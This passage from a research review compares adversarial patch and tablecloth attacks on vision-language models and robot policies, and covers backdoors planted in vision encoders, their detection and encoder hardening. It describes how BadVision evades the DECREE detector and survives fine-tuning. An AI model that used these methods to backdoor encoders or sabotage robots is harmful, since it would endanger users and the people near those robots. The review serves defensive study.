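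This explanation fits the web-agent results, which fall between the two. The attacker's content appeared in 38 per cent of GPT-4o's captions, but the attack achieved its goal in about half as many tasks because the agent also had to act on the false caption. The explanation would also show why transfer in LLaVA depended so heavily on the encoder when *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested untargeted attacks, which don't require different models to interpret the features in the same way.

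*Revisiting CroPA* warns against comparing targeted success rates between VLMs that combine images and text in different ways, because the method affects how much an attacker can control the output. The transfer it found from BLIP-2 to its descendant InstructBLIP resembles transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' near-identical pairs more than transfer between two products that share only an encoder.

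The surrogates also differ. *VCP-Attack* uses eight encoders, whereas most Prismatic VLMs have one of only three encoder arrangements, so much of the variety in an ensemble of eight Prismatic VLMs comes from their language models and projectors. Jiang and colleagues and Zhao, Du and colleagues also varied the image at random during optimisation, much as Hu and colleagues did. Schaeffer and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from trying more sophisticated methods, which might have changed their findings.

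Several later papers attribute weak transfer to overfitting. *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that existing attacks easily overfit one model or prompt and then fail on another. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) presents an attack designed partly to avoid overfitting to a single fixed surrogate objective. *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transfer between different VLMs as poorly understood, even for attacks that use only the encoder.

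A larger pixel budget does not explain the better results for captions, because *VCP-Attack* changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, while Schaeffer and colleagues allowed any pixel values. Researchers could test the other differences directly with Prismatic models. They could optimize an image so that its features in a single CLIP encoder match a false caption, then try it on Prismatic models that have the same language model, some with that encoder and some with a different one. If the attack succeeded often only on the models with that encoder, this would be much stronger evidence for a shared-encoder vulnerability than success on GPT-4o, whose encoder is unknown.

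Different measures of success also explain part of the gap. One counts a caption that leans toward a cockatoo, another requires an answer that is both harmful and useful, and a third requires a changed shopping basket. The 95.6 per cent that *VCP-Attack* reports for GPT-4o is therefore compatible with the 10 per cent that Wu and colleagues report for GPT-4o agents. The picture also fills the whole input in captioning but only a small corner of a web page, where the agent has a task from its user that competes with the attacker's.

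Results on closed models are also hard to reproduce. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which tests transfer to leading commercial models, cautions that their outputs can depend on provider updates and text-generation settings. Two studies of the same product may have tested different versions, possibly with different vision encoders.

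## Experiments on robot policies

A robot policy receives new camera images many times during a task, so it can sometimes recover from an early mistake. Researchers therefore judge an attack by the robot's success rate under it, which is the share of attempts the robot completes within a set number of movements. Most of the experiments here use LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the objects, and the Goal suite varies the goal. The Long suite contains longer tasks with several steps.

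Researchers commonly run ten attempts per task, or 100 per suite. A success rate near 50 per cent then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for one suite and 5 points for the average of all four.

### A patch computed on OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues, who derived the linear-alignment bound, also built an attack called UPA-RFAS based on the same idea. It produces a single patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers about 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image. They optimised the patch on OpenVLA, pasting it onto robot images at random positions and angles.

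In each round of the optimisation, the attack first takes eight steps to find a nearly invisible perturbation, of at most 2/255, that weakens the patch's effect. It then keeps that perturbation fixed and takes 50 steps to strengthen the patch. A patch that still works despite this perturbation should depend less on quirks of the surrogate. The main objective is to displace the features output by OpenVLA's encoders and projector. Two smaller terms draw the language model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble words such as "put" and "left" instead of the user's instruction.

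The table shows average success across the four suites, in per cent:

| Target policy | No patch | Surrogate fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite | Surrogate trained on real-robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version trained on all four suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate version for each suite | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

Lu and colleagues call the results in the last column "physical", referring to the surrogate's training data, a set of real robot recordings called BridgeData V2. The target policies still ran in the LIBERO simulator.

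The patch nearly disabled one model fine-tuned from OpenVLA but had little effect on π0, which is related to OpenVLA only in that both were built on the public SigLIP encoder.

Even the 6-point drop on π0 may have little to do with the pattern on the patch, because the transfer tests had no random patch for comparison. On OpenVLA, a patch of random noise lowered average success from 76.5 to 71.7 per cent, so an unfamiliar square in the picture might have lowered π0's success by about as much as the transferred patch did.

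There is good evidence that the attack on OpenVLA-OFT works by displacing visual features. Lu and colleagues removed parts of the attack's objective one at a time, using the four separate targets and the surrogate trained on real-robot data. Without the feature-displacement terms, average task success rose from 61.5 to 85.75 per cent. Removing the attention term, the word-similarity term or the first stage of each round changed it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

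In the same setting, task success fell from 79.75 per cent with a patch covering 3 per cent of the image to 39 per cent with one covering 7 per cent and 20.75 per cent with one covering 10 per cent. Larger patches give the attacker more pixels to control, but they also distract the policy more, and Lu and colleagues did not test random patches of the same sizes to help separate these effects.

The patch was also tested on a real robot in three tasks, with three runs each, and the robot failed in all nine runs. The paper presents this as a qualitative check and does not name the policy that controlled the robot. The failures do not show how much the optimised pattern contributed, because there were no comparison runs with an ordinary printed square.

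### Patches computed from encoder features

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which can make a robot fail without access to the weights of the language model's layers or to the action head. The attack optimises a patch to move the image features away from their clean values and to change how similar those features are to the vectors for the words of the instruction.

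Xu and colleagues count the projector as part of the encoder. Each developer trains its own projector, so the attacker needs somewhat more than the public SigLIP weights.

Xu and colleagues tested 50-by-50-pixel patches in LIBERO. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 74.7 per cent to zero with their patch and to 53.3 per cent with a patch of random noise. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.2 to 35.2 per cent (85.7 with noise), and π0 from 85.4 to 53.9 per cent (80.6 with noise). For OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which also use a wrist camera, they gave each camera its own patch.

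These results establish that displacing visual features is enough to stop a robot from completing its task, at least in simulation. They do not measure transfer, because Xu and colleagues show a different patch for each policy. The extra camera may explain why OpenVLA-OFT and π0 held up better than OpenVLA, but the policies differ in many other ways.

### One tablecloth for several policies

In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control one ordinary object, a 60 by 40 centimetre tablecloth, instead of pasting a patch into the camera images. The cloth lies flat under or near the objects, so the fixed camera and the wrist camera both film it from changing distances and angles as the robot moves.

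Liu and colleagues started with a plain, light grey cloth and allowed the pattern to change each colour value by at most 64/255. They computed the pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, using 296 camera frames from four tasks in the Spatial suite, and randomly rotated, mirrored and shifted it during optimisation. They then used the pattern unchanged on all 40 LIBERO tasks with π0 and π0.5.

The optimisation maximises

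D = ‖z − z₀‖² / m

where z is the list of m features from which OpenVLA-OFT predicts its actions when the patterned cloth is present, and z₀ is the same list for the plain cloth. These features come from the last layer of the language model, so the attack is not aimed at the vision encoder in particular.

The software that computes the pattern draws the cloth slightly differently from the LIBERO simulator, which changed the features by 16 per cent on average even for a plain cloth. If z₀ came from the simulator, the optimisation would include that difference in the attack's effect and favour patterns that increased it. Liu and colleagues avoid this by drawing the plain and patterned cloths with the same software. This correction lowered π0.5's success rate under attack from 61.5 to 49 per cent.

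They tested four conditions, which make it possible to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of having any cloth on the table. The table gives average success in per cent:

| Condition | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75 | 94.00 |
| Plain cloth | 75.75 | 92.75 |
| Cloth with a random pattern | 56.00 | 86.42 |
| Cloth with the optimised pattern | 13.25 | 49.00 |

The random-pattern results are averages over three patterns with the same strength and nearly the same smoothness as the optimised one. On π0, the plain cloth alone lowered success by 14 points, a random pattern lowered it by another 20, and the optimised pattern by a further 43. On π0.5, distraction accounted for less than 8 of the 45 points lost. The optimised pattern therefore harmed both policies substantially more than an unfamiliar cloth would.

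π0.5 often failed by choosing the wrong object. In one attempt it put a carton of milk in the basket instead of the ketchup, and in another a green bottle instead of the soup. π0 tended to keep moving without finishing the task. Some successful attempts were also much slower: one that took π0.5 92 movements with a plain cloth took 348 with the optimised one.

The strength of the attack varied with its random starting point. Across four repetitions on π0.5, the optimised pattern lowered success by between 32 and 45.5 points relative to the plain cloth. All these tests were run in simulation, and Liu and colleagues leave testing a printed cloth to future work. A printed cloth would add differences in ink, lighting and folds to the drawing problem described above.

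### Why the two attacks differ on π0

UPA-RFAS lowered π0's success by 6 points in Lu and colleagues' tests, while the tablecloth lowered it by 76.5. Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by running UPA-RFAS and EDPA in two ways, first as patches in the camera images and then as patterns on the same tablecloth:

| Attack | Patches, π0 | Patches, π0.5 | Tablecloth, π0 | Tablecloth, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
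| Random pattern | 72.50 | 86.50 | 56.00 | 86.42 |
| UPA-RFAS | 63.25 | 83.50 | 25.25 | 64.25 |
| EDPA | 49.25 | 68.25 | 14.25 | 57.00 |
| RefCloth | – | – | 13.25 | 49.00 |

With the UPA-RFAS pattern on the tablecloth, π0 had a success rate of 25.25 per cent. Most of the difference between the two papers' results therefore seems to come from the surface that carries the pattern. The comparison is not exact, because Liu and colleagues computed the UPA-RFAS patch on OpenVLA but the cloth version on OpenVLA-OFT, without the attention term.

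The cloth covers much more of the image than a patch does. In a typical attempt, it covered 12 to 24 per cent of the fixed camera's image and 23 to 41 per cent of the wrist camera's, depending on the suite and the policy. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 4 per cent of the simulator's original 256-pixel image.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much each camera contributed by replacing the optimised cloth with a plain one in one camera's images while π0.5 performed the Object suite. Success was 98 per cent when both cameras showed a plain cloth, 88 per cent when only the fixed camera showed the optimised cloth, and 75 per cent when only the wrist camera did. When both showed it, success fell to 34 per cent. If the two effects had been independent, success would have been about 67 per cent (0.88 × 0.75 ÷ 0.98).

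This is a small common-mode failure inside a single robot. A camera with a clean view could often compensate for the other, but the cloth affected both at once. The two cameras also feed the same vision encoder, although the experiment cannot show whether a separate encoder for each camera would have helped.

Even the same kind of patch had different effects in the two papers. Lu and colleagues report 86 per cent success for π0 under UPA-RFAS, while Liu and colleagues report 63.25 per cent. Lu and colleagues placed the patch where it would not cover any objects. Liu and colleagues chose a new position for each attempt, showed the patch to both cameras and used a different fine-tuned version of π0. Random patches alone lowered that version's success rate by 17 points, so obstruction and distraction could explain much of the gap.

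The random patches are also an imperfect comparison for UPA-RFAS, because Liu and colleagues matched them to EDPA's two 57-by-57-pixel patches, which are larger than the UPA-RFAS patch. A random patch the size of the UPA-RFAS patch might have done less harm, so the 9-point difference between UPA-RFAS and random patches on π0 could understate the effect of the optimised pattern.

The EDPA results are the most useful for the question of shared encoders. Liu and colleagues computed the patches on OpenVLA-OFT from its visual features and instruction vectors, then tried them on π0 and π0.5. Compared with random patches in the same positions, they lowered success by 23 points on π0 and 18 points on π0.5. On the tablecloth, EDPA did almost as well against π0 as the attack that used all of OpenVLA-OFT. An attacker can thus get most of the effect on π0 by displacing OpenVLA-OFT's visual features,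 without optimising through its language model. This result is consistent with both the shared-weights and similar-features explanations.

### Textures on objects and patches for other models

Attackers can also put a pattern on an object that the robot handles. Liu and colleagues tested Tex3D, a published attack that recolours the target object, on a bowl. π0 succeeded in 154 of 160 attempts when the bowl had a re-created surface with no attack pattern, and in 151 when it had the optimised pattern. π0.5 succeeded in 159 and 158 attempts respectively. The optimised pattern therefore had almost no effect on either policy, even though both have encoders descended from SigLIP, as does the OpenVLA-OFT model on which the attack was based. The attack may have failed to transfer because a bowl covers far less of the image than a tablecloth.

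*UniTexture* (2026) reports that a single texture fixed to an object can disrupt a robot policy on many tasks without being adjusted for each one. It concludes that training a policy on varied tasks does not by itself protect it from a shared visual attack. However, this is transfer between tasks, and a policy uses the same encoder for all its tasks. The result makes a reusable attack more practical but does not show whether the attack would transfer to a separately built policy.

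*TAPDreamer* (2026) extends patch attacks to world action models, which both control a robot and predict how the scene will change. The attack optimises a patch on some source tasks and then reuses it unchanged on other tasks and models within the same benchmark. Each model keeps its own image preprocessing, so the patch has to work despite differences in resizing. The control is a random patch of the same size in the same position.

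*TAPDreamer* also reports tests on a physical SO-101 robot arm that has to pick up a banana and put it in a bowl. Each model was tested 50 times per condition, compared with nine runs in total for Lu and colleagues. But as with LIBERO, transfer between models within one benchmark may occur because the models learned from the same robot data. The results are relevant to shared encoders only to the extent that the tested models contain related ones.

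### A policy with a different encoder

A better test of the encoder's role is to try the same pattern on a policy whose encoder has a separate origin. Liu and colleagues did this with X-VLA, which they describe as built on Microsoft's vision-language model Florence-2. Florence-2's image encoder, a DaViT, has a different structure from SigLIP and DINOv2, so it cannot be a fine-tuned copy of either, though it may have learned some of the same features from similar images.

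In LIBERO, the cloth pattern that Liu and colleagues had optimised on OpenVLA-OFT affected X-VLA less than π0.5 or π0. X-VLA's average success rate was 97.65 per cent with a plain cloth, 97.2 per cent with a random pattern and 91.4 per cent with the optimised one. The optimised pattern therefore lowered it by about 6 percentage points more than the random one, compared with 37 for π0.5 and 43 for π0.

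A tablecloth pattern computed on X-VLA itself lowered its average success to 20.75 per cent, and one computed only on its Florence-2 features lowered it to 19.25 per cent. Direct attacks on X-VLA were therefore strong even though the transferred attack was weak, as would be expected if the transfer to π0 and π0.5 depended on their related encoders.

Results from a second simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, point the other way. RoboTwin has two-armed robots and three cameras, and Liu and colleagues tested patterns from three sources there. The table gives success in per cent:

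| Cloth | π0.5, adjusting a bottle | X-VLA, adjusting a bottle | X-VLA, hitting a block with a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 85.2 | 75 |
| Plain | 82.0 | 53.1 | 57 |
| Random pattern | 71.9 and 72.7 | 46.1 and 54.7 | 42 |
| Computed on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO | 67.2 | 14.1 | 2 |
| Computed on π0.5 in RoboTwin | 65.6 | 31.3 | 26 |
| Computed on X-VLA in RoboTwin | 56.3 | 3.1 | 1 |

The pattern from OpenVLA-OFT nearly disabled X-VLA, whose encoder is unrelated, but did only about 5 points more harm to π0.5 than a random pattern. With 128 attempts per condition, that difference could easily be chance. π0.5 also did worse with a pattern computed on X-VLA than with one computed on another version of π0.5. This 9-point gap is also too small to be certain of, but an explanation based on shared weights would predict the opposite order.

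X-VLA's general fragility in this simulator probably explains part of the reversal. A plain cloth alone lowered its success rate by 32 points in the bottle task and 18 in the hammer task. It had not trained with varied tablecloths, so many strong patterns might have made it fail. But fragility does not explain the whole reversal, because X-VLA still succeeded at least 42 per cent of the time in these two tasks with random patterns of similar strength. The optimised pattern must have displaced something that X-VLA relied on, even without a shared SigLIP or DINOv2 encoder.

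The two policies also differed in training. The π0.5 in this test had received further reinforcement learning on the bottle task, learning from its own successes and failures, which may have made it more resistant. A fairer comparison would put different encoders into policies with the same training and action head, then test one pattern on all of them in both simulators.

### Other explanations for transfer

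The collapse of OpenVLA-OFT under Lu and colleagues' patch is weak evidence about encoders because the policy shares every major part of OpenVLA except the output layer. An attack could also transfer through the shared projector or language model, as the partial transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' near-identical models suggests. Comparing OpenVLA with π0 avoids part of this problem because their language models and projectors differ.

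Shared training data is harder to rule out. Policies fine-tuned for LIBERO all learn from pictures of the same simulated arm, tables and objects, and may come to rely on the same details. Lu and colleagues' results offer a test of this. Their surrogate for the simulated experiments was trained on the Long suite, and the versions of OpenVLA-OFT were each trained on a different suite. Under four of the six earlier attacks used for comparison, the version trained on Long completed its task in only 3 or 4 per cent of attempts. When the surrogate was trained on real-robot data instead, the same version completed its task in 80 to 90 per cent.

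Both surrogates were versions of OpenVLA with encoders from the same source, so the difference must come largely from their fine-tuning. The other three suites showed much smaller gaps. An attacker with access to a company's fine-tuning data, or similar data, may therefore gain more than one who knows only which public encoder the company started from. UPA-RFAS depended less on matching data. Success on the Long suite was 3 per cent with the matching surrogate and 27 per cent with the other.

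Xu and colleagues report that their patches looked like parts of a robot arm. They hypothesize that the encoders had overfitted to the arm because it appears in nearly every training image. If so, robot training creates a common weakness that the original SigLIP and DINOv2 may not have. Lu and colleagues saw gripper-like shapes in some earlier attacks, but say that their own patch, which transferred better, did not resemble an arm.

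X-VLA's results in LIBERO suggest that shared training data alone does not explain why the attack transfers between policies. X-VLA presumably trained on the same kind of data as π0 and π0.5, since it succeeds so often in LIBERO, yet the transferred pattern hardly affected it there. Shared data may still strengthen an attack on encoders that are already related.

The effect of distraction varies with the policy and the test. Random patches lowered π0's success rate by about 5 points in Xu and colleagues' experiments and by 17 in Liu and colleagues', while a plain cloth lowered π0.5's by about 1 point. If a study reports only the success rates with and without an attack, readers could therefore mistake ordinary sensitivity to clutter for transfer. This is a serious problem for the UPA-RFAS result on π0, but a minor one for RefCloth's result on π0.5, where the random patterns had little effect.

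Attack success is hard to use as a measure of how closely two encoders match, because policies also differ in robustness. On the Spatial suite, the optimised cloth lowered task success from 99 to 59 per cent on OpenVLA-OFT, the policy Liu and colleagues had used to compute it. Task success fell from 98 to 60 per cent on π0.5 and from 89 to 12 per cent on π0. π0 lost almost twice as many percentage points as OpenVLA-OFT, even though the cloth had been computed using OpenVLA-OFT's own encoder.

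## Experiments that change the encoder itself: backdoors and hardening

The attack experiments described so far compare finished systems, which differ in several parts at once. Researchers can isolate the encoder better by changing only its weights and measuring how the downstream models change, since any difference must then come from the encoder. Some have used this method to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is in the picture. Others have used it to make existing models harder to attack.

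Backdoor and hardening experiments show what downstream models inherit when someone deliberately alters an encoder. They are weaker evidence about why ordinary perturbations transfer, because these perturbations exploit weaknesses that nobody planted and that unrelated encoders may also have.

### A backdoor in a published encoder

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) presented what they call the first backdoor attack on encoders trained without human labels. They considered two attackers: a provider that publishes a compromised encoder, and an outsider who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and publishes the altered version. Neither has access to the downstream developer's data or training process.

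Suppose the attacker wants classifiers to report a stop sign whenever a small square appears in the corner of a picture. The attacker needs at least one photograph of a stop sign, as a reference, and a collection of unlabelled images. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder with three aims:

1. Any picture with the square should produce features like those of the reference photograph.
2. The reference photograph should keep the features that the clean encoder gives it.
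3. Ordinary pictures should keep their original features too, so that the developer notices no loss of accuracy.

A developer who later trains a traffic-sign classifier on this encoder unknowingly completes the attack. The classifier learns to label features like the reference's as "stop sign", so it probably gives that label to any picture with the square.

In one test, Jia, Liu and Gong planted a backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A traffic-sign classifier built on that encoder gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99 per cent of pictures containing the attacker's trigger. Across their tests, accuracy on clean pictures usually fell by no more than 1 per cent. They also report high success rates for attacks on a public Google encoder and on CLIP. One altered encoder can carry backdoors for several downstream tasks, so classifiers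 that different developers build on it for different purposes could all inherit them.

### BadVision and vision-language models

An attacker has to control many more features to backdoor a VLM than a classifier, because a VLM describes an image's details instead of just assigning it a category. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) adapted the BadEncoder attack to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The attack seldom worked, and it also ruined LLaVA's performance on clean images.

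The BadVision attack tries to make a VLM describe every triggered image as if it were one target picture, such as a cat lying on a rug. The attacker has the clean encoder and 5,000 ordinary photographs, but knows nothing about the VLM or its tasks. The trigger is a universal perturbation of at most 8/255, which is much harder to notice than a white square.

Liu and Zhang first keep the encoder frozen and optimise the trigger, so that any image carrying it produces features as close as possible to the target picture's. They then fix the trigger and fine-tune the encoder to minimise

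L = L_e + L_u + L_f

Each term is a negative cosine similarity, so minimizing L brings features closer together. L_e compares triggered images with the target picture, and L_u compares the altered encoder's features for clean images with the original encoder's. L_f trains the altered encoder to respond to other perturbations as the original would, which helps hide the backdoor.

Optimising the trigger first means that the backdoor extends a weakness the clean encoder already has, so the weights need to change less. The table shows how much the change in weights adds. It gives the percentage of captions that mentioned the target's main subject, as an average over five image collections:

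| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | MiniGPT-4 (EVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation on the clean encoder | 25 | 2 |
| BadEncoder, adapted | 2 | 99 |
| BadVision | 100 | 99 |

The perturbations in the first and last rows have the same size limit. At that limit, an attacker who can only alter images succeeds a quarter of the time with LLaVA and almost never with MiniGPT-4, while one who can also alter the encoder nearly always succeeds.

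On clean images, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of 1.4 points, so routine testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. When the images contained the trigger, its performance fell by 77.6 per cent. An untargeted version of the attack took two hours to prepare and lowered the captioning score from 91.2 to 2.4.

Liu and Zhang also put the altered encoder into the 13-billion-weight LLaVA, which has a larger language model than the 7-billion-weight version they tested first. The attack again succeeded 100 per cent of the time, with no further backdoor training. ImgTrojan, an attack that trains the projector and language model on poisoned examples, had to be repeated for the larger model, and its success rate fell from 86.3 per cent on the smaller model to 65.7 per cent.

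*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models (VLMs), reports that fine-tuning almost any major component can create a backdoor. But an altered encoder can spread more widely than other components, because developers can put the same file into VLMs with different language models. Liu and Zhang's evidence for this comes from two sizes of one model family. A test with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which different teams built on the same CLIP encoder, would be more convincing.

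### Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Many developers train the encoder further, which might erase a backdoor. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their altered CLIP encoder in three passes over 30,000 clean photographs, and the attack still succeeded 94.17 per cent of the time on average. The similarity between triggered images and the target picture fell only from 0.85 to 0.79.

This is good evidence that light fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, but it is hard to extend to robot policies such as OpenVLA, whose encoders received far more training, with a different objective and very different images. A backdoor might survive that training too. To find out, someone would have to plant one in SigLIP, train a policy on that encoder and test whether the backdoor still works.

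### Detecting the trigger

DECREE, an existing test, examines the encoder itself by searching for a small perturbation that makes many different images produce nearly the same features. A backdoored encoder tends to have one. The DECREE score is the size of that perturbation as a fraction of the largest possible, and a score below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. Encoders altered with BadEncoder scored below this threshold. A CLIP encoder altered with BadVision scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223. When Liu and Zhang left out L_f, the score dropped to 0.051, so that term allowed the backdoor to escape detection.

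*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each incoming image instead. It divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid, blanks out the squares one after another in random order, and runs the encoder on the successive versions. A clean image's features change gradually as squares disappear. If the image contains a trigger, the trigger dominates the features, so they hardly change until enough of it is blanked out, and then they jump. The method detects this jump by clustering the features, and flags the image if they form more than one group.

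In a test of BadVision on 2,000 images, 100 of which carried the trigger, BackdoorIDS detected 97 per cent of the triggered images, compared with 41 and 7 per cent for two earlier methods. But it also flagged 23.78 per cent of the clean images, or about 450, so fewer than one in five flagged images carried the trigger. At the same rates, if one image in a thousand carried the trigger, there would be about 245 false alarms for each correct one.

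Larger squares reduce this problem but also lower the detection rate. Against another backdoor, BadCLIP, an 8-by-8 grid cut false alarms from 25.76 to 6.67 per cent and detection from 95.84 to 86.4 per cent. The method stopped working against BadCLIP once JPEG compression reduced image quality below 40 on a scale of 100.

The check added 3.2 seconds per image to the 9.9 seconds that LLaVA already took. That may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a robot that must choose its next movement several times a second. Huang, Li and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it and designs a trigger that fades gradually as squares disappear.

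### Replacing CLIP with a hardened version

Researchers can repair an encoder in much the same way they can sabotage it. In adversarial fine-tuning, they repeatedly compute attacks on the current encoder and adjust its weights so that those attacks do less harm. TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) does this with ImageNet photographs and their category names, training CLIP's image encoder to match each attacked photograph with its correct category rather than the others. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) notes that the resulting robustness carries over to other classification datasets without further training.

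Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give two reasons why TeCoA is less suitable for VLMs. It trains only on ImageNet's categories, so it may distort the features of everything else. It also compares only the directions of feature vectors, while a VLM's projector also receives their lengths. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every vector, TeCoA's loss would stay the same, but the projector would receive inputs unlike any it had been trained on.

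Their alternative, FARE, uses the original encoder as the standard. For an image x, it minimises

L_FARE = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training, φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder, and z can be any image whose pixels differ from those of x by no more than a chosen limit. The inner step finds the z that moves the features furthest from their original position, and training then pulls them back. Since z can also be x itself, the same objective keeps the features of clean images close to the originals. The projector and language model can therefore stay as they are.

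Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes in features have a limited effect on how CLIP matches images with captions. If an image's original feature vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most (2/10) × 0.5 = 0.1.

Hardening CLIP's ViT-L/14 took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2 per cent of the computation that trained CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then swapped the hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. The table gives average scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The number after each method is the pixel limit during hardening, and the attacks had access to the complete VLM:

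| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

The same replacement encoder made both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo more resistant to attack, with no other change to either model. The two have different language models and connect them to the encoder differently, so this result is the clearest evidence that one change to a shared encoder can improve separately built systems.

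The repair is only partial, however. Under attack, LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder kept about 40 per cent of its clean score, and switching to that encoder lowered its clean score by 11 points. The drop was proportionally larger for questions about text in images, where clean accuracy fell from 37.1 to 27.6 per cent. A web agent that reads screenshots might therefore lose more accuracy from the switch than a model that describes photographs.

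Targeted attacks were easier to stop. In one example, a perturbation of 4/255 to a street scene made ordinary LLaVA output an instruction to visit a web address, while LLaVA with FARE described the street. Only the encoders hardened at 4/255 fully resisted these attacks.

### Later results and natural images

Later methods improve on FARE in some respects. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy under attack 23.84 per cent higher than FARE's and clean accuracy 3.41 per cent lower. That comparison covers image classification, so it does not show whether a developer could put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) still used TeCoA and FARE as baselines.

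All these methods train against tiny, optimised changes to pixels, and resistance to those may not help with other difficult images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia and colleagues tested 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders. One test set, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered photographs that an older image classifier consistently misclassified. Another, RTA-100, contains 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a handwritten label naming a different object.

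The hardened encoders averaged 34.17 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6 per cent on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. The two groups performed about equally well on standard ImageNet photographs, but TeCoA and FARE both train on ImageNet, so they should lose the least accuracy there. Part of the gap on harder images may reflect the general loss of clean accuracy that Schlarmann and colleagues measured.

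SigLIP 2 performed best overall without this kind of hardening. It differs from CLIP in both training data and objective, so the comparison does not show why it did better. Jia and colleagues caution that they mostly tested frozen encoders with added task-specific layers, which may not behave like complete VLMs.

If many developers adopted the same hardened CLIP, their agents would probably become more resistant to computed perturbations but more vulnerable to misleading written labels. An attacker can write a label without a surrogate model, so the hardening could create a shared weakness that is easier to exploit than the one it reduces.

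### A repair learned on other robot tasks

Robot developers usually fine-tune the encoder, so replacing it with a hardened CLIP or SigLIP would discard what it learned from robot data. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried adding a repair to the existing weights instead.

They started with a policy trained on one suite of LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned its encoder to resist the EDPA patch attack described earlier. Subtracting the old encoder weights from the new ones gives an update, Δ = θ_robust − θ. They then added Δ to the encoder of a policy trained on another suite, without changing its action head or any other part.

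When both cameras showed an attack patch, an OpenVLA-OFT policy for the Goal suite succeeded in 22.2 per cent of attempts. Adding only the update learned on the Spatial suite raised this to 87.2 per cent.

Averaging the Spatial and Object updates did worse, at 76.6 per cent. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.094, so their average was shorter than either one typically was: 7.8, compared with a mean length of 10.6. Zhang and colleagues' method, called SN-TRV, keeps the direction of the average and multiplies it by 10.6/7.8, or about 1.35, to restore the length. The table shows the effect on policies for two suites that had not contributed to the update, as success rates in per cent:

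| Policy and suite | Clean, original | Clean, with update | Patch, original | Patch, with update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 | 97.2 | 22.2 | 95.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 | 92.4 | 10.0 | 79.4 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2 | 74.4 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 | 92.8 | 49.6 | 89.8 |
| π0, Long | 81.0 | 75.8 | 32.8 | 71.4 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers had computed the patches on the original policies. When they recomputed the patches on the repaired OpenVLA-OFT policies, success fell to 81.2 per cent on Goal and 46.6 per cent on Long, still far better than without the update.

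The update also protects only against attacks similar to those it was trained on. Under a different patch attack, AGSD, OpenVLA with the same kind of update completed its task in 2.0 per cent of attempts on Goal and 0.8 per cent on Long. Training the update with another method, SARF, raised these rates to 71.8 and 43.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested π0 policies on a real PiPER robot arm, running 100 trials of each of four tasks under each condition. Printed patches lowered average success from 68.0 to 20.3 per cent. An SN-TRV update from two other tasks raised it to 45.8 per cent, close to the 48.5 per cent achieved by training against the attack on the task itself.

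This is much stronger physical evidence than the nine real-robot runs by Lu and colleagues. However, the researchers report no trials with an ordinary printed pattern, so distraction could account for some of the original drop. They also do not report how well the repaired robot worked without a patch.

### When a downstream developer receives a repair

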